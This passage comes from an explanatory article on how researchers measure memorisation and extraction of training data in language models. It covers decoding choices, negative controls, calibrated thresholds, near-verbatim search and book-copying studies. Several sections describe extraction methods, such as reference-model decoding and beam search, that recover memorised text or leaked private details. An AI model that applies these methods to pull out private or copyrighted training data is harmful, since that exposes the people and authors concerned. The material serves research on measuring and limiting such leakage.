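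But the gains from longer prefixes level off, and some passages never reach the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but several long stretches stayed below the threshold at every prefix length. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, most of the book stayed below it. Longer prefixes also make the test less like ordinary use, because a user who supplies 800 tokens to get the next 50 has typed in 16 times as much of the book as the model returns.

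Changing the decoding scheme can raise or lower q. Raising k in top-k sampling divides the probability among more tokens, which lowers q for passages that were already possible. It also admits target tokens that a smaller k would have excluded, so q rises from zero for some passages. Hayes and colleagues found both effects with Pythia 2.8B and the Enron emails. About 1.5% of the passages had at least a 10% chance of appearing in a single attempt at k = 2, compared with fewer than 1.3% at k = 40. With more attempts, k = 40 extracted more passages.

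An attacker can also use a decoding scheme designed for extraction. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri study training passages in which the model doesn't rank every target token first. They estimate that these make up about 90% of training sequences and call them partially memorised. This evidence alone doesn't justify that label, because a passage the model had never seen would usually also contain tokens it doesn't rank first.

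At each step, Chen and Shokri's attack compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, such as a smaller one from the same family, and favours tokens to which the target model gives an unusually high probability. It recovered some ten-token suffixes in which one or two tokens were not the target model's most likely choice. For those suffixes, q is zero under greedy decoding and one under the attack's decoding scheme, although the weights are the same. The attack needs only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some commercial services provide, but an ordinary chatbot user would not decode text this way.

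Beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds, can have a similar effect. Cooper and colleagues report that in one attempt it often produces a nearly exact copy of a suffix whose q under sampling is only about 0.1%. Extracting a suffix with a low q under top-k sampling may therefore still take only a few queries.

### Prompts taken from the text itself

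All these measurements use real text as the prompt, which limits what they show about ordinary use. To recover a book with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, a person would need to have half of it already. For suffixes near the 0.1% threshold, that person would also have to pick the right output from about 1,000 without knowing which one matched the book. Cooper and colleagues say that nobody would realistically copy a book this way.

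The measurements are therefore much better evidence of what the weights contain than of what readers are likely to receive. The value of q could be higher or lower after a request such as "write out the first chapter". The 14 models are also completion models, which continue a text, whereas most people use chatbots trained to answer requests.

An attacker is more likely to have the real prefix when the target is private information. Chen and Shokri consider an attacker who has part of a leaked document, or a copy with the personal details blacked out, and wants to recover the rest. This attacker has the true prefix and may be able to check the answer. Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can verify a phone or credit card number by other means, so one correct output among many wrong ones could be enough. A value of q that poses little practical risk for a page of a novel can therefore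 pose a serious risk for a card number.

A high q also doesn't show where a model learned a passage. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that appear widely online. A model could have learned them from websites even if its developer didn't train it on the book.

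## Comparison with text the model never saw

A model can also correctly continue text that was not in its training data, so a match with a training passage does not always show memorisation. In a 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues gave the open model OLMo 2 32B 50-token prefixes from Wikipedia and checked whether greedy decoding chose the correct next token. It did so for 65% of passages from the training data and 58% of passages from articles dated after training ended. Most of the correct predictions on the training data therefore need no memory of the particular article.

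Long matches can be predictable too. A model that starts counting from 1 will probably go on to 100 whether or not a training document did. In the first study of extraction from large language models, published in 2021, Carlini and colleagues found many false positives of this kind, including long repetitions of "I love you".

A negative control is the same test run on text the model cannot have memorised. It measures how often the test gives a positive result for reasons other than memorisation.

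### Matches that come from the prompt

The simplest case is a prompt that contains the text. Cooper and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data and of 3,000 later articles, and told it to repeat each one word for word. The model copied 70.1% of the training texts exactly and 70.6% of the later ones. A tester who tried only the training texts could have reported an extraction rate of 70%, but this rate is not evidence of memorisation, because the model copied text it had never seen about as often.

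In 2021, Carlini and colleagues noticed that "repeat after me" prompts satisfied their definition of extraction, so they used only short prefixes. But even a short prompt can give too much help if someone has searched for one that works. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) proposed counting a text as memorised if a prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model produce it. A program searches for the prompt, which usually looks like gibberish. One of their test cases is a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take."

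Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for Gretzky's 17-token line with Llama 2 13B. They then found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. Brunson said that you can think about the worst possible scenario, but then you have to do something about it. Both prompts gave the target's tokens a geometric mean probability above 90%, so q was at least 17% for Gretzky's line and 9% for Brunson's.

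Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, which is all over the internet. The Brunson result shows only that passing this test doesn't prove memorisation. Because it is a single example, it doesn't show how often the test gives false positives. Brunson's prompt also contains several words of his remark, while Gretzky's contains none of the line. A rule that added one token to the prompt's length for each token the prompt shared with the target would have rejected Brunson's prompt and accepted Gretzky's.

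### Earlier negative controls

As a control, Hayes and colleagues (2024) compared the Enron emails with 10,000 emails from a 2007 dataset for training spam filters, which was not part of Pythia's training data. With 500,000 attempts and p = 90%, the rate for Pythia 2.8B was 0.3% on the unseen emails and 4.4% on the Enron emails. Memorisation is the most likely reason for most of this gap, but the two collections contain different kinds of email, and some of the gap could arise because one is more repetitive than the other.

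Cooper and colleagues ran two controls in their study of books. The first used Phi 4, which its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised much of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but Phi 4 reached the 0.1% threshold in only four small areas of the book. These areas contain famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which Phi 4 probably learned from other sources.

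The second control used Llama models and four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix came near the threshold. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only one of about 62,000 passages had a q above 10^−16, and only with prefixes of 200 tokens or more.

These controls make it very unlikely that the 0.1% threshold counts unseen prose as memorised. They also suggest that the threshold is far too strict, since the q of the most predictable unseen passage was about 13 orders of magnitude below it. A passage with a q of one in a million would fail the test, although no passage in the new novel came close to that probability.

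### How the matched comparison works

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, the 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, uses the negative control to set the threshold. The tester first chooses the passages to test, called candidates, and a set of controls. The controls must match the candidates in type of source, format and length, but the model must not have trained on them or on near-duplicates of them. A copy with one comma changed would teach the model almost the same text.

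Before looking at any results, the tester fixes the model, the way of choosing prompts, the decoding scheme and the scoring method. The score can be q itself. The tester then computes q the same way for every control and candidate.

Each candidate receives a conformal p-value, which depends only on how its score ranks among the control scores. With N controls,

p-value = (1 + number of controls whose q is at least as high as the candidate's) / (N + 1).

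A small p-value means that few or no unseen passages were as probable as the candidate. The tester chooses a false-positive rate α in advance and claims memorisation if the p-value is at most α.

The same rule can be written as a threshold on q. Let K be α(N + 1), rounded down to a whole number. The calibrated threshold is the Kth-highest control score, and a candidate must exceed it.

Suppose a tester has 19 controls (all scores in this example are invented). The highest q among them is 5 × 10^−4, the next is 2 × 10^−5, and the rest are below 10^−7. The tester then scores three candidates.

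| Candidate | q | Controls at least as high | p-value | Claim at α = 10% | Claim at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^−2 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | yes | yes |
| B | 10^−4 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% | yes | no |
| C | 10^−6 | 2 | 3/20 = 15% | no | no |

At α = 10%, K is 2 and the threshold is the second-highest control score, 2 × 10^−5. At α = 5%, K is 1 and the threshold rises to the highest score. At α = 1%, K is zero and no candidate can count as memorised, however high its q. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

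If the model never saw a candidate, and the tester chose it in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks. The chance that it ranks in the top two is therefore 2/20, or 10%, whatever the distribution of the scores. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only make false claims rarer.

This test needs no special rule for "repeat after me" prompts. They raise q as much for the controls as for the candidates, so the threshold rises too and the test does not classify the candidates as memorised.

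### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits how often the test wrongly claims that an unseen passage is memorised, but not how many memorised passages the test misses. Candidate C in the example might be memorised but need a different prompt.

The limit also applies only to the average false-positive rate over all the control sets a tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. The true false-positive rate at that threshold is above the certified 0.1% for 44% of possible control sets, though for 95% of sets it is between 0.03% and 0.2%.

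Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false positives when many passages are tested. At a rate of 0.1%, the test would wrongly flag about five of 5,000 unseen passages. If the batch also contained five memorised passages and the test flagged them all, about half of the flagged passages would be false positives. With 5,000 controls, the standard correction for multiple tests can keep the chance of any false positive below 5% only for batches of up to 250 candidates.

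The comparison depends on the quality of the controls, which can fail in two ways. If some of the controls were in the training data, they tend to raise the threshold, and the test misses more memorised text. If the controls are less predictable than unseen text of the same kind as the candidates, the threshold is too low and the test produces too many false positives. The second failure is harder to detect, and worse for anyone relying on a positive result.

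Some mismatch of this kind is likely when the control is later text. A model may assign a higher probability to an article about an event in 2022 than to one about an event in 2024 because it learned the facts from news reports, without memorising the article. Some works have no close match. Cooper and colleagues point out, for example, that Arthur Conan Doyle will not write another Sherlock Holmes story. A tester could use other recent mysteries instead, but would then have to say that the comparison is looser.

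### Short and long matches on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of 10 or 50 tokens.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
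|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold for q under top-k sampling, at α = 0.1% | 0.95 | 8.9 × 10^−6 |
| Calibrated memorisation rate at that threshold | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the same test flags text the model cannot have memorised. For 10-token suffixes, it is about 24% of the rate for training passages. So we would expect roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions even if the model had never seen the text, although we cannot tell from this comparison which ones they are. The problem is likely to be worse for studies that count shorter matches.

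For 50-token suffixes, the floor is close to zero. It comes from a single control that greedy decoding reproduced, and this control turned out to contain text from before the training cutoff.

Greedy decoding makes the shorter suffixes look more memorised, even after subtracting the floor. But the floor differs between the two lengths, so this compares a lenient test with a strict one. Under top-k sampling, the tester can set the same false-positive rate for both. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needs a q above 95%, because the model gives many unseen suffixes of that length a probability close to 1, while a 50-token suffix needs a q of only about one in 112,000. The calibrated memorisation rate is the share of training passages above the threshold minus the false-positive rate, and it gives more evidence of memorisation for the longer suffixes.

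A few bad controls can change the result considerably. Cooper and colleagues found 12 controls that contained older text. At the strictest false-positive rate, about 0.02%, the threshold is the single highest control score. Removing the 12 controls raised the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Calibration also helps compare models of different sizes. Larger models predict all text better, so a higher raw rate might not mean more memorisation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, with sampling from the whole vocabulary, the calibrated rate was 7.62% for the 7B model, 9.08% for the 13B and 11.38% for the 32B. Each model had its own threshold, so better general prediction is unlikely to explain the increase.

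### Thresholds for single books

A lawyer who wants to know about one book can't use a false-positive rate for a population of passages, because the book's windows overlap and share a plot and characters, so they are not independent draws. Cooper and colleagues therefore score every window of the book and every window of a control book that the same author published after the model's training. They set the threshold at the highest q in the control book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

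Because the threshold depends on one window, the researchers first removed passages that the control book quotes from older sources. For example, Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". An AI model searched the web for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each passage before removing it.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B use 50-token prefixes and suffixes, and coverage has the same meaning as before.

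| Book | Threshold for q | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10^−21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10^−27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10^−24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10^−24 | almost none | almost none |

Only one window of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, exceeded its threshold, even though the book was in the training data. This is reassuring about the method because it shows that the test doesn't flag everything from Books3.

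The census thresholds have no guarantee like the one for Wikipedia, and another control book could easily have produced a different maximum. The passage from *Great Big Beautiful Life* with a q above 10^−16 would have exceeded all four thresholds, although it isn't a direct counterexample because it had a longer prefix, which makes text easier to predict. It is still a good reason to pay more attention to the last column, where the results barely depend on the exact threshold. Even if the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* were 100,000 times higher, more than half of the book would remain above it.

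### Memorised but out of reach

Even a q as small as 10^−16 can be evidence of memorisation, which is easier to understand from the probabilities per token. A 50-token suffix with a q of 10^−21, the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, has a geometric mean probability of 38% per token, compared with 48% at 10^−16. That difference of ten percentage points per token makes the whole suffix 100,000 times as likely. No passage of the author's own prose in the control book had a q as high as 10^−16.

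Such a passage is still useless to someone trying to copy the book, who would need about 3 × 10^16 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. For the same chance within 100,000 attempts, the mean probability per token would have to be about 81%.

Cooper and colleagues therefore define extractable memorisation by two conditions. The passage must exceed the threshold from a matched comparison, which is evidence that the model memorised it. A fixed procedure must also produce the passage with near certainty within a stated number of attempts, as described earlier. For *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the book meets the first condition, but only 12.3% meets both when the limit is 100,000 attempts.

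Both conditions are necessary because a "repeat after me" prompt would count as extraction without the first, and text that nobody will ever see the model produce would count without the second.

The second condition allows methods other than sampling if they use about the same amount of compute. A version of beam search that uses about as much compute as 20 samples recovered, word for word, passages covering 10.4% of the book. Some of these passages, covering 1.8% of the book, would probably not have appeared in 100,000 samples.

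Even passages that meet both conditions may lack robust probability, because the definition doesn't require q to stay high under ordinary prompts.

The first condition has no real counterpart for harmful answers. Working instructions for a fraud do the same damage whether the model memorised or composed them, so a tester doesn't need to rule out general ability. A negative control is still useful for checking the judge, since harmless answers that it labels as harmful would inflate q.

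### Completing text that was not in the training data

Two papers from 2025 question how much a match can prove. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document, and in 151,598 cases greedy decoding reproduced the next 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

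When Liu and colleagues instead deleted any text that had five consecutive tokens in common with a sequence, the share fell to about 1%. They then searched the original data for text similar to a random selection of the surviving sequences, and found near-duplicates for every one. The few completions that survived the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model composing a complex passage without similar text to draw on.

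*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes repeating the experiment with a smaller OLMo 2 model. Software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the memorised sequences. Such text tends to exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting one exact wording leaves many others.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object more generally that producing a training text doesn't prove that a model memorised it, since a model that can add may correctly answer a sum it has never encountered. They trained small models on deduplicated web text and used greedy decoding to complete training sequences from 32-token prefixes. With very small training sets, the models reproduced every sequence. As the training sets grew, the share reproduced fell almost to the share for 10,000 unseen sequences, but not to zero. They conclude that,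 at that point, "all successful training data extraction is attributable to generalization".

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates of training data from the text it treats as unseen. A model that still completes a famous quotation after one version is deleted from the training data may have memorised another version. They also argue that a negative result for one procedure has no bearing on a calibrated result from a different one.

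The reply explains most of the 40%, but Liu and colleagues had already given much the same explanation. They were mainly criticising the practice of deciding what was in the training data by looking for shared runs of tokens, and their results show that it is unreliable.

Near-duplicates are a weaker objection to the finding by Morris and colleagues. Their extra deduplication step may have missed near-duplicates, but they tested training text and unseen text from the same source in the same way and found no difference on average. This is compatible with the results for OLMo 2 and Llama. Popular books and Wikipedia articles appear online in many copies, which makes them more likely to be memorised. A study that removes this repetition and averages over random web pages should find less memorisation.

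Morris and colleagues also found evidence that text can be memorised without being extractable. In some of their tests, a method based only on how well the model predicts a text identified training sequences with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 means guessing, even though greedy decoding reproduced none of them.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is harder to answer. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a New York Times article, and produced up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. One method replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After further training on copies of this kind, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original text word for word.

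No copy was a near-duplicate of the original under Cooper and colleagues' near-verbatim tests, which allow five edits in 50 tokens. By that definition, the original was never in the training data, and flagging it would have been a false positive. Yet the model's weights clearly encode the text, which the model pieced together from the copies.

Training data is unlikely to contain thousands of garbled copies unless someone puts them there. But the experiment shows that a high q can be strong evidence that the model contains a text and still leave open whether the developer trained it on a recognisable copy, although people usually infer both.

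## How close and how long a match must be

An exact-match test does not count an output as a copy if it differs from the original by a single comma, although a reader would still see it as one. A tester who wants to count such copies has to decide how many differences to allow and how long the matching text must be. Both choices affect q. One study could report that models reproduce most of a book largely because it counted matching fragments of only a few words.

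### Counting the differences

Researchers usually count differences in tokens. The Hamming distance between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which their tokens differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-token substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one sequence into the other. If each word is a token, "she then sat down by the old" and "she sat down by the old door" have a Hamming distance of six, because the extra "then" shifts every later word. Their Levenshtein distance is only two, because deleting "then" and adding "door" turns the first into the second.

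Levenshtein distance is closer to what a reader would call a small change, but it is a little stricter than it sounds when the output and the target have the same fixed length. Every insertion then comes with a deletion elsewhere, so an added word counts as two edits. A limit of five edits allows at most two added words, with one edit left for a substitution.

### Adding up the near matches

To give near-verbatim copies a probability, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of all the outputs that are close enough. For a tolerance of ε edits,

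q(ε) = Σ P(v | prefix), summed over every output v within ε edits of the target suffix.

When ε = 0, only the exact suffix counts as a match, so q(0) is the same as the verbatim q in the earlier sections. For 50-token suffixes, the researchers mostly allow up to five edits.

One of their examples is a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, tested on Llama 1 13B. The model produces the exact suffix with q = 0.1431, or about once in seven attempts. Two slightly different versions have probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. The chance that an attempt produces one of the three is therefore

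0.1431 + 0.1477 + 0.0671 = 0.3579.

There are many more near matches, and adding those that the researchers' search found raises the total probability to 0.716, five times the verbatim value. For a 95% chance of seeing the exact suffix, a user would need 20 attempts, but only three to see it within five edits. The greedy output is one of the near matches, so the usual greedy test records a failure even though the model gets the passage almost right most of the time.

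### Why listing and sampling are too slow

For an exact suffix, one pass through the model gives q. For a near-verbatim match, a tester would have to score every qualifying sequence, and the number of sequences within ε substitutions of a 50-token suffix is

Σ C(50, r) × (V − 1)^r, summed over r = 0, 1, …, ε,

where V is the size of the vocabulary and C(50, r) is the number of ways to choose which r tokens to change. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, there are more than 10^12 sequences within two substitutions and about 7 × 10^28 within five. Insertions and deletions add still more. Nearly all of these sequences have a negligible probability or none at all, such as a version of the passage with "jazz" where the book has "the".

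The tester could instead sample outputs and count how many come close enough. If q(5) is 1%, the tester needs about 300 outputs for a 95% chance of at least one hit, and one hit is weak evidence of the rate. Cooper and colleagues estimate that measuring a probability of 0.1% reliably takes about 100,000 outputs, which would contain around 100 hits. For a test of 10,000 passages, that is a billion outputs.

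### A search that gives a lower bound

Their alternative, decoding-constrained beam search, looks for the most probable outputs directly. In the main experiments, it keeps up to 20 partial continuations of the prefix at a time. At each step, it extends each of them with each of the 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and updates each candidate's probability under top-k sampling. It then keeps only the 20 most probable candidates, except after the last token, when it keeps them all.

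The tester removes candidates more than five edits from the target and adds up the probabilities of the rest. Each probability is exact, but the sum leaves out any near matches the search missed, so it is a lower bound on q(5). The sum is the same on every run.

The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one *Gatsby* passage and Llama 2 7B, it gave a bound of about 1% on the probability of a near match, which was 89.4% of the average estimate from 10,000 samples. A set of 20 samples would have contained a near match only about one time in five.

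Beam search works because it explores outputs made mostly of the model's highest-ranked tokens, and a 50-token output can't have a high probability if it often departs from these. A token that isn't ranked first has a probability of at most one half. Ten such tokens would bring the probability of the whole output below 0.1%, whatever the other 40 were, so an output that reaches 0.1% contains at most nine. By the same reasoning, at most two of its tokens can rank below tenth.

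The search can still drop a good continuation early because of one improbable token. If it drops all of them, the lower bound is zero, so a low value is not evidence that q(5) is low. The researchers can also calculate an upper bound by tracking the probability they drop, but they find it is often too loose to be useful.

A variant reduces computation by dropping any partial output that can no longer finish within the tolerance. This is simple for Hamming distance, because a mismatch at one position stays a mismatch. For Levenshtein distance, a later deletion can realign the output with the target, so the program compares each partial output with target openings of several lengths and drops it only when all of them are more than five edits away. This variant uses the target to guide the search, so only someone who already has the text can run it. Someone without the text could run the basic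 version, which uses the target only at the end.

### What five edits reveal

The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data.

| Test | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% under top-k sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The figures in the bottom row come from the search and may be too low. Allowing five edits raises the greedy rate by about as much as switching from greedy decoding to sampling. As a negative control, the researchers ran the same tests on 5,000 later Wikipedia passages. The rates stayed close to zero even with five edits allowed, so the looser standard doesn't seem to produce many chance matches at this length.

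The effect is larger for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B. The search found 4,324 passages with a near-verbatim probability of at least 0.1%. If only exact matches count, 1,606 of them fall below that threshold, including 1,289 with a verbatim probability of exactly zero. Yet the 1,606 passages have an average near-verbatim probability of 8.6%, and some of the 1,289 have one above 85%.

An exact match often fails because of a trivial difference. A typical one is whether a space follows a dash, as in "money— that" and "money—that", and one version that differs only in this way has a probability of 0.777. If the book file's spacing requires a token outside the model's 40 most likely, the exact-match probability q is zero however well the model has memorised the sentence. Such a zero therefore does not show that the passage is safe from copying.

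The ratio of verbatim to near-verbatim q varies with the model and the text, so no fixed factor converts one into the other. With Llama 2 7B and *Gatsby*, the exact text accounts for about 28% of the near-verbatim probability of the median extracted passage. Larger Llama 2 models spread more probability over variants, possibly because they learned from several editions. With OLMo 2 7B and Wikipedia, the median share is only 0.03%, and it rises slightly with model size. Nearly half of the passages extracted from OLMo 2 7B have zero probability of an exact match.

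### A low q and a first-try copy

Cooper and colleagues found that beam search often needs only one attempt to copy a suffix almost exactly when its q under sampling is about 0.1%. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first token of a memorised suffix has a probability of 2%, and the other 49 average 94% once the model has started on the passage. Then q is about 0.1%. If the model gives the remaining 98% to a different first token, which leads into ordinary prose where even the most likely tokens average 60%, greedy decoding chooses that token and never reaches the passage.

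But the probability of the ordinary prose falls much faster. Nine tokens later, the memorised passage is already more probable, and by the end it is about 70 million times as probable. Beam search will find the memorised passage if it stays among the 20 best candidates for those first few tokens. Sampling rarely finds it, because nearly all of the probability is spread across other outputs, each extremely unlikely by itself.

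Allowing near-verbatim matches also makes the search easier. A suffix with a verbatim probability q of 0.1% may have a near-verbatim probability many times higher, and finding any one acceptable version is enough.

This matters to anyone who controls the decoding, which includes everyone who has the model's weights. Beam search can also return only its most probable output, so the user doesn't have to find the one correct copy among 1,000 samples. For someone using a chatbot with its usual random sampling, the relevant q is still the one under sampling.

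### Why fifty tokens

Most of the results so far use 50-token suffixes, a standard length in extraction research. Fifty tokens is about 37 English words, or two or three sentences. The exact number is arbitrary, but researchers use a long suffix because a long match is unlikely to be a coincidence, as the Wikipedia controls described earlier confirm.

If a model reproduces a 50-token passage with five evenly spaced substitutions, the longest identical run may be only eight tokens, or about six words. This near-verbatim match is still strong evidence of memorisation because the runs occur in one output, in the right order, with single wrong tokens between them. A six-word run in an otherwise different paragraph would be much weaker evidence.

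The 50-token convention is a compromise between detecting memorisation and judging whether a copy could replace the original. Fewer tokens may be enough to detect memorisation, but 50 are very few for judging whether a copy could replace a novel of 100,000 tokens, which is 2,000 times as long.

### Five-word matches and "85–90%" of a book

Counting much shorter matches gives a much higher figure. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that, after fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 can reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books.

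The task was to expand a plot summary into full prose. The researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They trained the models to write the excerpt when given the summary, the author's name and a word count. They tested the models on summaries of 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. In the "cross-author" tests, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested on books by 32 other authors.

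For every excerpt of a test book, they drew 100 outputs at temperature 1. They looked for runs of at least five consecutive words that also occur anywhere in the book, and removed any part of a run that repeated five or more words of the summary. Their coverage score, bmc@5, is the share of the book's words that lie in a remaining run from any output. The coverage percentages for open models in earlier sections required exact matches of 50-token suffixes, so they aren't comparable with bmc@5.

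Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36%, and its longest run in any one output was 26 words. The results after fine-tuning on Murakami vary greatly, as these four books show.

| Book (GPT-4o) | Coverage | Longest run in one output | Distinct runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 91.88% | 394 words | 249 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 53.76% | 354 words | 106 |
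| *The Client* | 47.16% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 42.95% | 17 words | 0 |

Coverage scores alone don't show whether a model produced long passages or only short ones. *The Client* and *Between the World and Me* have fairly similar coverage, but the model produced hundreds of consecutive words from *Between the World and Me* and never more than 20 from *The Client*. Even after the researchers pooled every output for *The Client*, the longest stretch of covered words was 66.

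The current version of the paper reports that, in the cross-author tests, 76.6% of the covered words are in runs of five to nine words and 5.6% are in runs of 50 or more. Most of the average score therefore depends on matches too short to be convincing on their own. Since average coverage in these tests is 48.54%, runs of 50 or more words make up roughly 3% of a typical book. For *Coraline*, the share in long runs is far higher.

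### Chance, prompts and missing controls

Short matches can still be good evidence if there are many more of them than chance would produce. Liu and colleagues measured chance overlap in an appendix by pairing each of 30 books with three unrelated ones. Average coverage was 0.90% when they scored the text of one book against the other, and 11.10%, with a standard deviation of 4.41 points, when they scored the fine-tuned models' outputs for one book against the other.

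This partly answers the objection to short matches. Average coverage is 35.24% when the fine-tuning and test books share an author and 48.54% in the cross-author tests, so coincidence can explain less than half of it. But some individual results are close to the average for unrelated books. GPT-4o's coverage is 19.59% for *On Chesil Beach* and 20.05% for *Portnoy's Complaint*, both about two standard deviations above that average.

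The floor of 11.10% is also higher than GPT-4o's average of 7.36% before fine-tuning, when the model had a summary of the right book. The two averages cover different sets of books and models, but the comparison suggests that fine-tuning on novels makes a model's prose overlap more with any novel. Some of the increase after fine-tuning would then not come from memorising the test book.

Measuring chance overlap with an unrelated book doesn't account for the help a model gets from the prompt. The researchers asked for summaries that were about half as long as the excerpts and kept the characters' names and the original order of the sentences. Removing exact five-word overlaps doesn't remove all of this help.

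For example, the opening of *Coraline*, which the paper prints beside its summary, describes dogs with "names like Hamish and Andrew and Jock". The summary has "names like Hamish, Andrew, and Jock". Because the summary omits the first "and", it contains no five consecutive words of the original phrase. A model expanding the summary could naturally add that "and", and so add seven words to its coverage without having memorised any of the book.

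Liu and colleagues tested whether summaries that shared more with their excerpts led to more copying. For each of 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they took the length of the longest match and correlated it with four measures of overlap between summary and excerpt. Every correlation was within 0.09 of zero. This is good evidence that the prompts don't explain the long runs. It is much weaker evidence about the short runs, which make up most of the coverage, because the test used only the longest match for each combination.

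The summaries left out most of the wording, containing on average about 20% of an excerpt's content words and 57% of its proper nouns. A model could hardly reach 92% coverage of *Coraline* by rearranging the summaries, and no summary could supply a run of 394 words. Coverage also rises strongly with a book's popularity (a rank correlation of 0.70 with its number of ratings on the website Goodreads). Memorisation would explain this better than prompts that leak the text, since popular books appear in more places online.

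The agreement between the three models is less informative. Their scores for individual books correlate at 0.90 or more, which the researchers attribute to shared training data. But all three models received the same summaries, so any words the prompts supplied would also tend to produce the same matches in each.

A negative control with unseen books would separate these explanations. A tester would take novels published after the models' training, summarise them in the same way, run the same fine-tuned models and calculate coverage. The score would reflect both chance and help from the prompt. Comparing unrelated books can't replace this control, because the prompt then describes a different book from the one used for scoring.

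The objections are therefore strongest for books like *The Client*, where coverage is high but there are no long runs, and very weak for *Coraline*, *Between the World and Me* or *Sapiens*, for which Gemini produced a run of 445 words. Fine-tuning on Murakami can't have taught the models those passages, so they must have learned them earlier.

### Fragments and a continuous copy

Even if every short match came from memory, 90% coverage would not mean anyone had received 90% of a book. The score pools 100 attempts at every excerpt, which add up to about 100 times the length of the book. A reader would need a copy of the original to write the summaries, pick the matching fragments out of the invented text, and put them in order.

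Liu and colleagues suggest that reproduced text of this kind could substitute for the original works. The coverage score doesn't support that, since nobody could read the pooled fragments as a book. The long runs are better evidence, because a run of 394 words is about a page of a novel, and the model wrote it from a description of events, with no preceding text to continue.

However, the longest run is the best result from a very large number of outputs, so it doesn't show how often the model produces such a run. If a run appeared in one of the 100 attempts at its excerpt, that would be compatible with any per-attempt probability q from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The evidence of fidelity for these passages is excellent, but a claim of robust probability would also need the number of attempts that succeeded.

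Cooper and colleagues obtained a near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, using a deterministic procedure that started from the first few words of the first chapter. They did not need to supply later passages or use the original to sort the output.

High coverage in the sliding-window test doesn't guarantee that the model can produce a continuous copy, because the test gives it the correct preceding text at every position. To produce a continuous copy, the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

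An exact-match q is of little use for a text as long as a book. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 99.9%, the chance of sampling 100,000 tokens without an error would be about 4 × 10^−44. But if the model returned to the text after each error, a typical output would contain only about 100 wrong tokens, and most readers would call it a complete copy. For a book, the tester has to score how similar the whole output is to the original, then estimate how often outputs reach a given score.

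The *Harry Potter* procedure involves no random choices, so anyone who repeats it with the same weights, prompt and settings should get the same near-perfect copy each time. This is much stronger evidence of a usable copy than any pooled percentage, but it covers only one book, which the researchers chose because the model had memorised it so thoroughly.

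## Counting harmful answers in repeated samples

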